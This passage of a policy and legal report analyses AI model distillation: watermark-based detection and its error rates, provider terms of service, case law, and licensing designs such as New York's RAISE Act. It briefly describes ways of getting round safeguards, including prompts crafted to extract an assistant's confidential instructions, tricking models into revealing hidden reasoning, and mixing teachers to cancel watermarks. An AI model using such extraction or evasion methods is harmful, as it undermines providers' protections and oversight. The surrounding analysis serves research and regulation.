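and the suspect's score is the sum of λ_i over all the questions. One question tells the auditor very little, because the two groups overlap heavily. If each question favours distillation by only 0.1 on average, though, 500 of them add up to 50, which is decisive if the questions are independent of one another. In the experiment, the total separated the two groups completely. The test flagged every distilled suspect, a true positive rate of 1.0, at a significance level of 0.02.

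The 0.02 reflects the number of shadow models, because a p-value computed by comparing the suspect with 50 independent shadows can't be lower than 1/51. No independent model was flagged. To reach a level of 0.001 this way, an auditor would have to train 999 independent shadows, which would take a great deal of compute for large models. Decoy watermark keys take much less, because the teacher only has to generate some more text with each.

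The perfect score also comes from favourable conditions. The suspects had the same base model and training procedure as the shadows, and the auditor knew questions that the distilled suspects had trained on. A provider that had identified B's accounts might have such a list, but it would already have good evidence against B. The independent models had all learned from reference answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would clear a model that had learned to reason from a different teacher, as B would probably claim its model had.

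### How often a flag would be wrong

Even if the test worked equally well outside the laboratory, the chance that a flagged model was a student could be well below 98%. If a regulator tested 200 models, of which 10 were students of the teacher in question, the test would flag all 10. It would also flag about 2% of the other 190, or roughly 4 models, so more than a quarter of the 14 flags would be wrong.

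The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given model is a student are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A flag is 50 times as likely for a student as for an independent model, so it raises the odds to 50 to 19, a probability of about 72%. That might be enough for a civil court that requires a claim only to be more likely true than not, but it falls far short of what a criminal court would require.

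One way to improve on this is to use a stricter test. At a significance level of 0.001, the decoy-key test would wrongly flag an average of 0.2 of the 190 innocent models, but at the widest watermark window it would also find only 4 or 5 of the 10 students. Another is to test only models already under suspicion. If account records make it 50% likely that B distilled A's model, a flag from the 2% test raises the probability to 98%, provided that the records and the test don't share errors.

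A regulator with a long list of teachers will get more false flags. Testing 200 models against ten teachers takes 2,000 tests, which at a significance level of 0.02 would produce nearly 40 false flags. The regulator has to set a stricter level for each test, and will then miss more students.

### Models that claim to be another model

A new model introducing itself as ChatGPT or Claude is weak evidence of distillation, although users sometimes take it as proof. This can happen in several ways without deliberate distillation. The web is full of conversations in which a chatbot states its name, and a model trained on those pages may repeat the most common name. Sander and colleagues point out that training on AI-written text can be unintentional, for example when crowd workers use ChatGPT for their tasks. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation for the OpenAI answers in its own training data.

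The name may even be correct, if the service passed the question to the other company's model, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did.

A distiller can easily remove the teacher's name from the training text with a search, or fine-tune the student to give a new one. Developers who were careless with web data are therefore more likely to release a model that identifies itself as another model than those who set out to conceal distillation. Such a mistake may still be a reason to run a proper test.

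### Shared data, several teachers and chains of students

Public AI-written text is a problem for the better tests too. If A's customers post watermarked answers online and B's web crawler collects them, B's model can inherit the watermark even though B never queried A's model. This would probably be undetectable with small amounts of marked text, given how much marked text the decoy-key test needed. But anyone who fine-tunes on a public dataset of A's answers would look exactly like a distiller who had collected them through an API.

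Distilling from several teachers can hide their watermarks. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers whose green lists were exact opposites. The watermarks cancelled out, and the p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ with one teacher to 0.28 with both. When the two teachers used different kinds of watermark, both watermarks remained detectable but were much weaker. Adding more teachers with random keys made detection steadily harder, while the student's performance stayed about the same. Distillers who draw on Claude, GPT and Gemini models at once, as the American agencies allege, may get this protection unintentionally.

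The reference-based method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training. If one model wrote the answers and another rewrote them, the method might identify the first, the second or neither. Rawat and colleagues leave this question open.

Chains of distillation raise a similar difficulty. If Developer C trains a model on the outputs of B's student, C's model is also a distilled descendant of A's. But B's student reproduces A's watermark only faintly, and C's model would learn from that faint version. None of the experiments measured how much of the watermark remains after two steps. Without a watermark, the auditor has to tell a student of A from a student of B when B's model resembles A's. This problem shows up in the QwQ and R1 results, where each model appears as a possible teacher of some version of the other.

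### What a regulator could prove

A strong watermark result is the best proof of distillation available from a finished model. If the key was secret and the auditor followed the procedure, the suspect's text can depend on the key only because someone trained the suspect, or an ancestor of it, on marked text. But the provider must not be able to choose the key afterwards. If it tried 1,000 keys on a model that had not been trained on marked text and reported only the best match, it would expect a p-value of about 0.001 by luck. A regulator could prevent this by having providers deposit their keys before the suspect model's release, and by running the test itself.

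Such a result would show that the marked text reached the suspect's training data. It would not show who collected the text, whether B broke a contract or knew where the text came from, or how much the student gained. In one experiment by Rawat and colleagues, the correct teacher already ranked first among four candidates after the student had trained on 32 examples, so a clear trace could appear even if the student gained almost no ability.

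Proving that a model is not a distilled descendant is much harder. B may have removed the mark or fine-tuned the student until the mark faded, or the auditor may have tested the wrong subject. B may also have used the teacher in a way that leaves little text to trace, such as only grading the student's own attempts. That student would have seen none of the teacher's marked answers, unlike the students in these experiments, which all trained on text the teacher had written.

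The power to demand documents would therefore help a regulator more than a better test would. Even a flag with a one-in-four chance of being wrong could justify asking B for its training data and its invoices from resellers. Complete records can show which teacher's outputs B used, how many, and where it got them. If B claims to have lost the records, the regulator has only the test result and its error rate to go on.

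## What terms of service and model licences can enforce

If Developer A can show that Developer B trained a model on A's outputs, but B's training run stayed below the threshold, A can't accuse B of breaking the licensing law. A has to rely on private law, which includes the contract B accepted with its account and the general rules against misusing other people's works, secrets and computers. The accusations of 2025 and 2026 were made in reports, letters and press statements rather than lawsuits, so they have not tested how well private law works in such cases.

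Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, two well-known sceptics, noted in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that providers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but had not sought damages or court orders. They thought the providers had good reason not to sue, because copyright probably protects neither a model's outputs nor its weights. Companies that extracted abilities from American models still faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences in 2026, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

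### What customers agree to

OpenAI has separate terms for individuals and businesses. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January, cover individual ChatGPT users outside Europe, and its *Europe Terms of Use* cover those in Europe. Business and API customers accept a services agreement. The current version dates from 1 January 2026, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. The May 2025 version contained a training ban with two exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, add no separate rule on training with outputs.

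Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover its API and business products. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives their effective date as 17 June 2025. Developers who use Google's models through its API accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Terms | What the customer may not do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | Use outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI, or extract outputs automatically |
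| OpenAI, businesses and API (May 2025) | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, apart from the two exceptions |
| Anthropic, businesses and API (as of November 2026) | Use the service to build a competing product, including to train competing models; resell it without approval; help others do either |
| Google, Gemini API (as of April 2025) | Use the service to develop competing models, or extract or replicate the models behind it |

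All of these bans cover only the training of competing models. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) once went further, prohibiting the use of its services to develop any "machine learning models or related technology". ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, which describes the terms in 2026, still lists a ban on developing competing models.

OpenAI's two exceptions in May 2025 show how broadly it read "compete". Business customers could use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell those models, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. An insurer could therefore train a private model to sort claims, while Developer B's general-purpose model would clearly compete. A law firm that trained its own drafting assistant on ChatGPT's answers would be a harder case, because lawyers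 also use ChatGPT for drafting.

OpenAI restricts what customers do with outputs, while Anthropic says that customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service". A company that used Claude for customer support for a year, and only then decided to train a rival model on the saved answers, could argue that it never accessed Claude for that purpose. OpenAI's wording covers the later decision, but its May 2025 agreement did not list the training ban among the clauses that survive termination. A customer could have closed its account and argued that the ban no longer applied to outputs it had kept.

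*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025 and found that they varied substantially in strictness. DeepSeek's terms of January 2025, for example, expressly allowed customers to use outputs to train other models, including by distillation.

### Breach of contract

California law governs most OpenAI and Anthropic customers' contracts. To win a contract claim under it, A must prove that a contract existed, that A performed its own part or had an excuse not to, that B broke the contract, and that A suffered a loss as a result. If B opened an account in its own name, A can easily prove that a contract existed.

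*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the leading case for enforcing standard terms over data that copyright doesn't protect. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put its listings online for paying users, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but still enforced the licence against him. It reasoned that copyright is a right against everyone, while a contract generally affects only the parties to it.

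Proving that B accepted the contract is harder if B bought access through a proxy service. The proxy opened the accounts and accepted A's terms, and B may have accepted only the proxy's. A could argue that the proxy acted as B's agent. A could also sue B for inducing the proxy to break its contract, which requires proof that B knew about the contract and intended to cause the breach. A's terms are public and well known in the industry, so B's knowledge shouldn't be hard to prove.

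B's main legal defence would be preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 2022, a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and the court thought its contract claim was too much like a copyright claim. In 2024, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the original claims by X, formerly Twitter, against the data collector Bright Data. He objected that X was trying to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users.

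Henderson and Lemley think such rulings threaten AI providers' terms too. A provider that assigns outputs to its customers closely resembles X. The best reply is that A is enforcing B's promise not to build a competing model with the answers, rather than trying to stop copying. B may still save, print or publish them, and copyright gives nobody a general right to prevent competition.

That reply raises a different problem, because California law voids contracts that restrain anyone from carrying on a lawful business. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's highest court held that courts must weigh how restraints between businesses affect competition, rather than void them automatically. It is hard to predict how a court would rule on A's ban. A could say that the ban protects an expensive investment and leaves B free to train on everything else. B could answer that the leading providers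 all impose similar bans, which together leave few frontier models to learn from.

Contract claims may be stronger in Europe. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from the airline's website in breach of its terms. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, the database directive does not limit the terms its owner can impose by contract. National contract and competition law still apply. Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

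### What a successful claim would recover

Suppose B paid A $100,000 in fees over a year, and A lost $5 million in profits because customers moved to B's model. Under Anthropic's terms, A could not claim the lost profits, because both sides exclude them. A could claim other damages only up to $100,000, the amount B had paid in fees in the previous 12 months. The only exception is for the parties' duties to cover certain claims by outsiders, so it would not apply to A's own losses.

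OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was much better for the provider. It generally excluded lost profits, except when a customer broke the use restrictions, which included the training ban. It also capped damages at 12 months' fees, except for wilful misconduct, so in the example A could claim the whole $5 million if it proved the breach was deliberate. The consumer terms limit only OpenAI's liability, so they don't cap what an individual user might owe.

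Anthropic might avoid the cap on damages in its terms by suing for fraud. California law does not let a contract limit damages for wilful injury, and the state's highest court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this includes caps on the amount. However, the court said the rule does not apply to a simple breach of contract, so Anthropic would have to show that the distiller broke a separate legal duty, for example by using a false identity to get access.

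Even without a cap, the loss would be hard to prove. A would have to show that it lost sales because B trained on its outputs, not because B had good engineers or charged less. That requires evidence of how much the outputs improved B's model, which none of the public accusations has included.

A court order might be more useful than damages. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but keep the right to ask a court for an order. OpenAI's exception covers orders "to stop unauthorized use or abuse of the Services". That clearly covers an order to stop B from sending more queries, but less clearly an order to delete the finished student, which B can run without OpenAI's service.

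There is some precedent for ordering a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete models it had developed with users' photos. But the commission is a public regulator, and Everalbum agreed to a settlement. To get a similar order in a contract case, the frontier developer would have to persuade the court that money could not repair the harm. If the distiller had already published the weights, deleting its own copy would achieve little.

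Against a foreign company, an arbitration award can be easier to enforce than a court judgment. China, like most countries, has joined the New York Convention, which requires courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards with few exceptions. No comparable treaty is in force between the United States and China for ordinary court judgments. A would still need to prove that B agreed to the arbitration clause, which is again difficult if a proxy opened the accounts.

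The terms probably have the most effect on companies with offices, assets and customers in the United States. For their detection experiments, Rawat and colleagues wanted pairs of models where one was unlikely to have learned from the other. They mostly chose models from different American organisations, on the assumption that legal constraints limit distillation between them. This assumption is reasonable because an American company has more to lose from a lawsuit, and a few former employees could provide the evidence for one.

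### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright would avoid the problem of acceptance, because it binds people who never agreed to any terms. A would have to show that it owns the copyright in the outputs and that B copied protected expression. American law is against A on ownership, since a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. A customer who heavily edits an answer may own copyright in the edits, but that would not give A any copyright.

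A has also given its customer any rights it had in the outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic both assign their rights in outputs, "if any", to the customer, except that OpenAI keeps its rights in ChatGPT's voice recordings. Anthropic's assignment is "subject to" the customer's compliance with the terms, so a distiller who broke them might not receive the rights. OpenAI's assignment to business customers has no such condition. This difference matters only where copyright protects the outputs. British law has protected some computer-generated works without a human author since 1988, so Anthropic's condition could be useful there.

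*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* shows what a model provider could do if copyright protected its model's answers. To train a legal search tool, Ross obtained material based on headnotes, the short case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The material came through LegalEase, a contractor with access to Westlaw. In 2025, a federal judge held that Ross had infringed the copyright in over 2,000 headnotes and rejected its fair-use defence. Ross appealed. Because human editors had written the headnotes, Thomson Reuters could sue Ross directly even though Ross had obtained the material through another company, which a provider of machine-written answers cannot do.

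Trade secret law doesn't require a human author. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, A would have to show that the information was valuable because others did not know it, that A took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that B obtained it by improper means. The Act treats deception as improper but expressly permits reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it), and B would argue that distillation is reverse engineering.

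*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is A's best authority. Compulife offered the public life insurance quotes from a secret database, and the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. An appeals court held that collecting so many could be improper even though anyone could request a single quote. A distiller also sends a very large number of ordinary queries. The comparison is imperfect because the bot reproduced part of an existing database, while a student model doesn't contain the teacher's secret weights.

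Just Security calls it a novel question whether outputs extracted in this way qualify as trade secrets. Ordinary answers are unlikely to qualify, since A sells them to anyone who pays and lets customers publish them. Anthropic's terms classify outputs as the customer's confidential information. Hidden reasoning is more likely to qualify, because providers encrypt it, do not intend to show it to customers, and now block attempts to recover it. A company that tricked a model into printing thousands of hidden traces would find it harder to claim that it had only studied a product it bought.

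In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had used a doctor's credentials to get access and then sent prompts designed to reveal the assistant's confidential instructions. The claims included misappropriation of trade secrets, unauthorised computer access and breach of the terms of use. The alleged conduct was taking instructions rather than training a student model, but it raises many of the same legal questions as distillation.

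### Computer access and unfair competition

The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. Breaking the terms of service does not by itself violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money, which his department forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use that part of the database. If B opened an account in its own name and used it for distillation, B would have a similar defence.

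A's claim under the CFAA gets much stronger once A has shut B out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop, and got round a block on its IP addresses. An appeals court held that this access was unauthorised. A distiller who returns under a false name after a ban, or logs in with stolen keys, has done something similar. Just Security therefore suggests that the CFAA may fit the alleged campaigns better than trade secret law, but adds that criminal charges against people in China would be hard to enforce.

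The CFAA also has a weakness as a private remedy, because A might recover the cost of investigating fake accounts but nothing for the student model B now sells. A must show a loss of at least $5,000 in a year, which the investigation could easily cost. But the Supreme Court suggested in *Van Buren* that the Act covers technological harms such as damaged files, not the value of what someone learned.

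Unfair competition law is of limited use to A, even though its complaint, that B got an expensive product cheaply, seems to fit. The old authority is *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), in which one news agency copied another's war reports and sold them as its own. Later courts have limited the case to time-sensitive information such as breaking news, whereas a worked solution to a maths problem is just as useful for training a month later. California's statute is broader, but private plaintiffs can generally get only a court order or the return of their own money or property, which would not include B's profits from selling the student.

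Germany's unfair competition act is more promising for A. It covers imitation of a competitor's product when the imitator dishonestly obtained the knowledge or documents needed to make it, and using false accounts could count as dishonest. A would still have to show that the student imitates the teacher's product in the legal sense. A student that has a different size and design and merely answers questions well might not qualify as an imitation.

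Chinese law could also apply, and most of the accused companies are in China. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling for ByteDance's Douyin against the company behind the camera app B612. Both apps turned photos into comic-style drawings, and the court found that B612's model closely matched Douyin's in structure and parameters. Such a match is evidence of copied weights, not distillation. But an amendment to China's unfair competition law, in force since October 2025, also prohibits obtaining another business's data by fraud or by bypassing technical controls. An American provider could bring a claim under this provision against a Chinese distiller, though it would have to convince a Chinese court that it lawfully held the data and had suffered harm in a market it does not serve.

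### Model licences that claim the student

A developer that publishes its weights cannot verify accounts or ban users, so it can rely only on its licence. Some developers try to extend their licence conditions to student models by defining those models as derivatives of the original.

The OpenRAIL licences, which researchers designed to allow open use while forbidding certain harmful uses, introduced this approach in 2022. They define a derivative to include any model created by "transfer of patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" of the original to make the new model perform similarly. The definition expressly includes distillation and training on synthetic data. Google used almost the same definition in its terms for the Gemma models.

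Both licences allow distillation on the condition that anyone who distributes the student passes on the same restrictions on use, such as bans on illegal activities. The purpose of these restrictions is closer to safety than to blocking competitors. If Developer B distilled a Gemma 3 model and published the student, it would have to give everyone who downloads the student a copy of Google's terms and make them accept the use restrictions.

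The definition covers a student only if someone transferred the patterns to make the new model perform similarly, so a model accidentally trained on a few Gemma answers from the web is probably not covered. A student that learned by having the teacher grade its attempts is a borderline case, because the grades are the teacher's outputs but the student might learn to solve problems in a way the teacher never would. Under Google's terms, outputs themselves are not derivatives, so a user can publish answers without attaching the licence to them.

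Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 forbade using the models or their outputs to improve any other large language model. Since Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, Meta has allowed this, but anyone who distributes a resulting model must give it a name that begins with "Llama". The Llama 4 licence of April 2025 has the same rule. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence from Meta.

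Developers don't always follow the naming rule. DeepSeek built two of its distilled students on Llama models and called them DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, with "Llama" near the end. The rule applied to one of them, which was based on Llama 3.1. A regulator tracing models' origins by searching for names that begin with "Llama" would have missed it.

DeepSeek and Google have dropped claims over student models in their newer licences. DeepSeek released R1 itself under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright and licence notice, and stated that users may distil R1 to train other models. The original V3, released a month earlier, had a licence with the OpenRAIL definition of derivatives, but DeepSeek changed to the MIT licence for the V3 update of March 2025. Google made a similar change with Gemma 4 in April 2026, using the Apache 2.0 licence,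 whose definition of derivative works does not mention outputs or distillation. The earlier Gemma terms still apply to the earlier models.

Calling a student model a "derivative" in a licence doesn't make it a derivative work in copyright law. The term only defines what people who accepted the licence promised. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects weights at all, because an automatic process sets the values rather than a person. A developer's staff may make creative choices about data and training, but they don't choose the billions of individual weights as an author chooses words.

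### Following one model down the chain

Suppose developer B accepts developer A's terms, distils A's model and publishes the student under the MIT licence. Developer C downloads the student and sells access to it. Developer D buys access from C and trains another model on the student's answers. B's student and D's model are both descended from A's model through distillation.

| Developer | What it does | Whose terms it accepted | Can A sue it for breach of contract? |
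|---|---|---|---|
| B | Distils A's model and publishes the student | A's | Yes |
| C | Runs B's student and sells access | B's MIT licence | No |
| D | Trains a model on answers from C's service | C's | No |

A's claim against B is for breaking a promise, and C made no such promise. Knowing exactly how B had made the student would not by itself make C a party to B's contract. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Hartford applies the same reasoning to published answers. He argues that since OpenAI gives users ownership of the output, they can publish it under an open licence, and OpenAI's restrictions do not bind whoever uses it next. That is right about the next user, but the person who publishes the data may still have broken their own promise to OpenAI.

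Suppose an app developer sells a year of transcripts from A's model to B, which uses them to train a competing model. Whether the seller is liable to A depends on the wording of A's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid using outputs to develop competing models, which the seller has not done, though it may have broken another rule. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product with its service. If the seller knew why B wanted the transcripts, Anthropic would have a good contract claim against the seller, but still not against B.

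A can sometimes sue companies further down the chain. If C paid B to distil the model, A can sue C for inducing the breach. Thomson Reuters brought such a claim against Ross alongside its copyright claim. If B and C are really one business using a shell company to avoid the terms, a court may treat them as one. If the hidden reasoning B obtained is a trade secret, A could sue a later recipient who knew, or had reason to know, that B obtained it improperly. That claim would be weak against C, which received only weights, because A would have to show that the weights still contained the secret.

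Suppose instead that B had distilled a Gemma 3 model and followed Google's terms. B would have to bind C to the use restrictions, and C would have to bind D. Each developer would be bound because it had accepted terms from the one before it. If C left out the restrictions, Google or B might have a claim against C, but D would not have agreed to them. C would not have agreed to them either if someone had uploaded B's weights to another site without the licence and C had downloaded them there in good faith.

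Open-source software licences depend less on this chain of promises, because software is protected by copyright. Anyone who copies a program needs the owner's permission, which the licence gives. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an appeals court held that a company that used open-source model-railway software without giving the required credit could be infringing copyright, not just breaking a contract. The owner can sue someone who breaches the licence even if that person got the program from a third party's website and never clicked to accept any terms.

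Sellers of physical goods have less control after a sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the printer company Lexmark had sold toner cartridges on condition that buyers would not reuse them. Impression Products refilled and resold the used cartridges. The US Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when Lexmark sold it. Lexmark might still have had a contract claim against the first buyers, but it had no patent claim against Impression Products.

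Copyright in weights would not be enough to control the whole chain either. If B's weights were protected by copyright, B could use that right to enforce its licence against C, who copies the file, but not against D, who only trains on answers. A would gain nothing from B's copyright. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), an appeals court held that players who used a forbidden bot in an online game had broken their contract but not infringed copyright, because using a bot did not involve copying or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner. By the same reasoning, D's training run would not infringe copyright in B's weights.

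To bind D, A would need a right in the outputs themselves that extended to anything a model learned from them. No existing property right clearly extends that far. Creating one would have large side effects, since anyone who trained on public web pages might owe something to every provider whose outputs appeared there.

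## How a training licence could extend to distilled models

A legislature could require Developer D to hold a training licence even though D never accepted A's terms. It would first have to define which models count as descendants of a licensed one.

Lawmakers could write the rule in at least five ways. They could regulate a student because of its teacher, lower the compute threshold for distilled models, test what the student can do, regulate the company instead of the model, or attach conditions to the teacher's licence. Four cases show how the results differ:

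- Developer A distils its licensed model into a small one and sells access to it.
- Developer B, a domestic start-up, trains a student on answers from A's API.
- Developer E, in a country outside the licensing scheme, trains a student on A's answers, which it bought through a reseller.
- Developer D, a domestic company, trains a model on answers from B's student and publishes the weights.

As in the opening case, A's licensed model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the licensing threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose each of the four smaller models took 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

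### Regulating a student because of its teacher

The first remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose is an inheritance rule. If a teacher model was above the threshold, its student would have the same duties as a model above the threshold. The rule would apply even if the teacher's developer had never released it, but not if the teacher was also below the threshold.

New York's legislature passed a rule of this kind in 2025 as part of the RAISE Act, whose text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). The Act defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if its own compute cost "exceeds five million dollars".

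The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, "to train a smaller artificial intelligence model with similar or equivalent capabilities". Nearly every part of that wording excludes some student models. Supervised learning means training on examples of the desired output, which includes a teacher's answers but probably not reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. A student as large as its teacher is not "smaller", and the sizes of most closed models are secret. If a student matched its teacher only at programming, its developer could argue that the two models' capabilities were not "similar". D's model is also outside the definition, because B's student is not a frontier model of the first kind.

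The $5 million cost floor matters even more. The Act counted only the cost of compute for the final training run, as reasonably assessed by the developer at average American cloud prices. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million. At that rate, $5 million pays for 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and B's student cost about $500,000, a tenth of the floor. If B had downloaded a base model with 30 billion weights and trained it on 10 billion tokens of A's answers, the final run would have cost about $1,800.

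Even if a student was above the floor, its developer might have had no duties under the Act. The duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on a single distilled model would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model. In practice, the clause mainly covered companies like A that distilled their own models, and only when the student was fairly expensive.

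New York dropped the clause when the State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed and replaced the whole article. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). The new definition of a frontier model uses the same threshold and method of counting compute as California's Senate Bill 53, and it no longer mentions distillation. Summaries written before the change, such as Eden's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), still describe the old clause.

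A legislature that wanted to revive it could drop the comparison of sizes, include every training method and cover later generations. It would then have to decide how to treat very small projects. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024. Without a minimum threshold, a student who fine-tunes a distilled open model over a weekend would need the same licence as A. The 2025 Act exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. The 2026 version exempts only those in New York State. Under an inheritance rule with the same exemption, Stanford researchers would have needed a licence for *s1*, which they trained on 1,000 examples.

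### A lower threshold for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos' second remedy is to divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces training compute. Assuming a tenfold reduction, a distilled model would trigger the American rules they discuss at 10²⁵ operations and the European ones at 10²⁴. They recommend only this remedy in their paper's summary. One advantage over an inheritance rule is that it applies regardless of the teacher's size, so a developer could not avoid it by distilling a model just below the original threshold.

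The lower threshold still misses all four cases. Each of the smaller models used 5 × 10²³ operations, one twentieth of 10²⁵, so the authority would have to divide the original threshold by 200 to cover them. In Europe, a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover the student in the earlier worked example, but one based on the lower estimate of a 2.5-fold saving would not.

The estimate would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that pace, ordinary training methods become ten times as efficient in about two years. The authority would have to keep lowering both the general and the special threshold. Otherwise, models trained without a teacher would go unregulated at levels of ability that once required a licence.

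Pistillo and Villalobos thought regulators could manage either remedy. At the end of 2024, fewer than 20 organisations had trained models with more than 10²⁵ operations, and fewer than 40 with more than 10²⁴. But they added that distillation is cheap enough for those numbers to rise quickly, and that a team of six developed Orca, one of the early models distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The authority would also need to know which models were distilled, unless it lowered the threshold for everyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower thresholds than those in existing laws. A lower threshold for everyone would be simpler to enforce, but every medium-sized developer would then have to apply for a licence because some of them might be distilling.

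### A trigger based on tested capability

The authority could instead ignore where a model came from and test what it can do. The same test would apply to B's student, D's model and a model trained without any teacher. Belfield suggests that if pre-release tests went badly, the regulator could require more tests, stronger protections around the service, or further training on different data. Pistillo and Villalobos defend one of their other proposals by arguing that models with equal capabilities should be treated equally, whatever technique produced them. A capability trigger meets that standard better than any rule about ancestry.

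Its weakness is that nobody can test a model before training it. That matters a great deal for A, whose run costs about $300 million and might produce a dangerous model that thieves could steal before the tests are finished. A late decision is easier for B to accept, because B loses a $500,000 run if the regulator refuses to let it release its student. However, the test has to come before D publishes its weights, because D cannot recall them afterwards.

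The tests would also have to allow for what users might do to the model. A student model that looks harmless when it answers briefly may become more capable when it reasons at length or after a little fine-tuning, so testers should try both, particularly if the developer plans to release the weights. They would need a fixed standard, such as whether the model gives substantial help in making a biological weapon, rather than the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

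Testing every small model thoroughly would be a heavy burden on researchers and start-ups. A regulator could reduce this burden by requiring a short automated test for all general-purpose models above a low compute level, and expert tests only for those that score highly. Developers would still have to run the short test on many harmless models. They would also have an incentive to make their models score low, so the regulator would have to run some of the tests itself.

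### Regulating the company

Another approach is to regulate a company once it reaches a certain size and cover all its general-purpose models. Such a company could not escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one, because both would belong to it. The authority would not have to prove which model was distilled from which. Small developers would have no new duties.

New York has adopted only part of this idea. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 law reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in California. A company is a frontier developer only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties concern models of that size. A therefore has to publish a safety framework and reports for its teacher, but not for its student. DWT's *NY Overhauls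 Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies that only use other developers' models through an API are not frontier developers. B, D and E have never trained a model above the threshold, so the Act does not regulate any of the four smaller models.

The Act may still require A to consider distillation, because large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models and send the state summaries of those assessments every three months. Using the teacher to write training data is an internal use. Whether A would have to mention a particular student depends on how the state's new oversight office interprets the provision.

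A stricter version could cover every general-purpose model that a large company makes. It would work well for A but would miss B until B grew. Distillation lets a company build a capable model without spending much, so the developers who benefit most from it would be the last to reach a trigger based on spending. A revenue trigger is a little better, because B's income may rise quickly if its student is good. New York counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, which would stop A from staying under the limit by moving its distillation into a small subsidiary.

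Belfield suggests making compliance a condition for accumulating large numbers of advanced chips. That would give the authority power over companies that need thousands of chips, such as A, but very little over B if B starts from a downloaded base model and so needs far fewer.

### Conditions on the teacher's licence

The authority already has to deal with the licensed developer, so it could make the developer's licence conditional on protecting the teacher model. The developer might have to verify its customers, keep records of their use, watermark the model's outputs and deposit the watermark keys with the authority. It might also have to report suspected distillation and declare every model it distils itself.

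The 2025 version of the RAISE Act contained early versions of such conditions. According to AGORA's copy, large developers had to describe in their safety protocols how they would test whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The Act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Large developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, which could include "unauthorized use of a frontier model" if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. A large extraction campaign through false accounts might have qualified.

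The 2026 version includes neither provision. Its list of incidents covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if death or injury results. A distiller who collects the model's answers does not access the weights.

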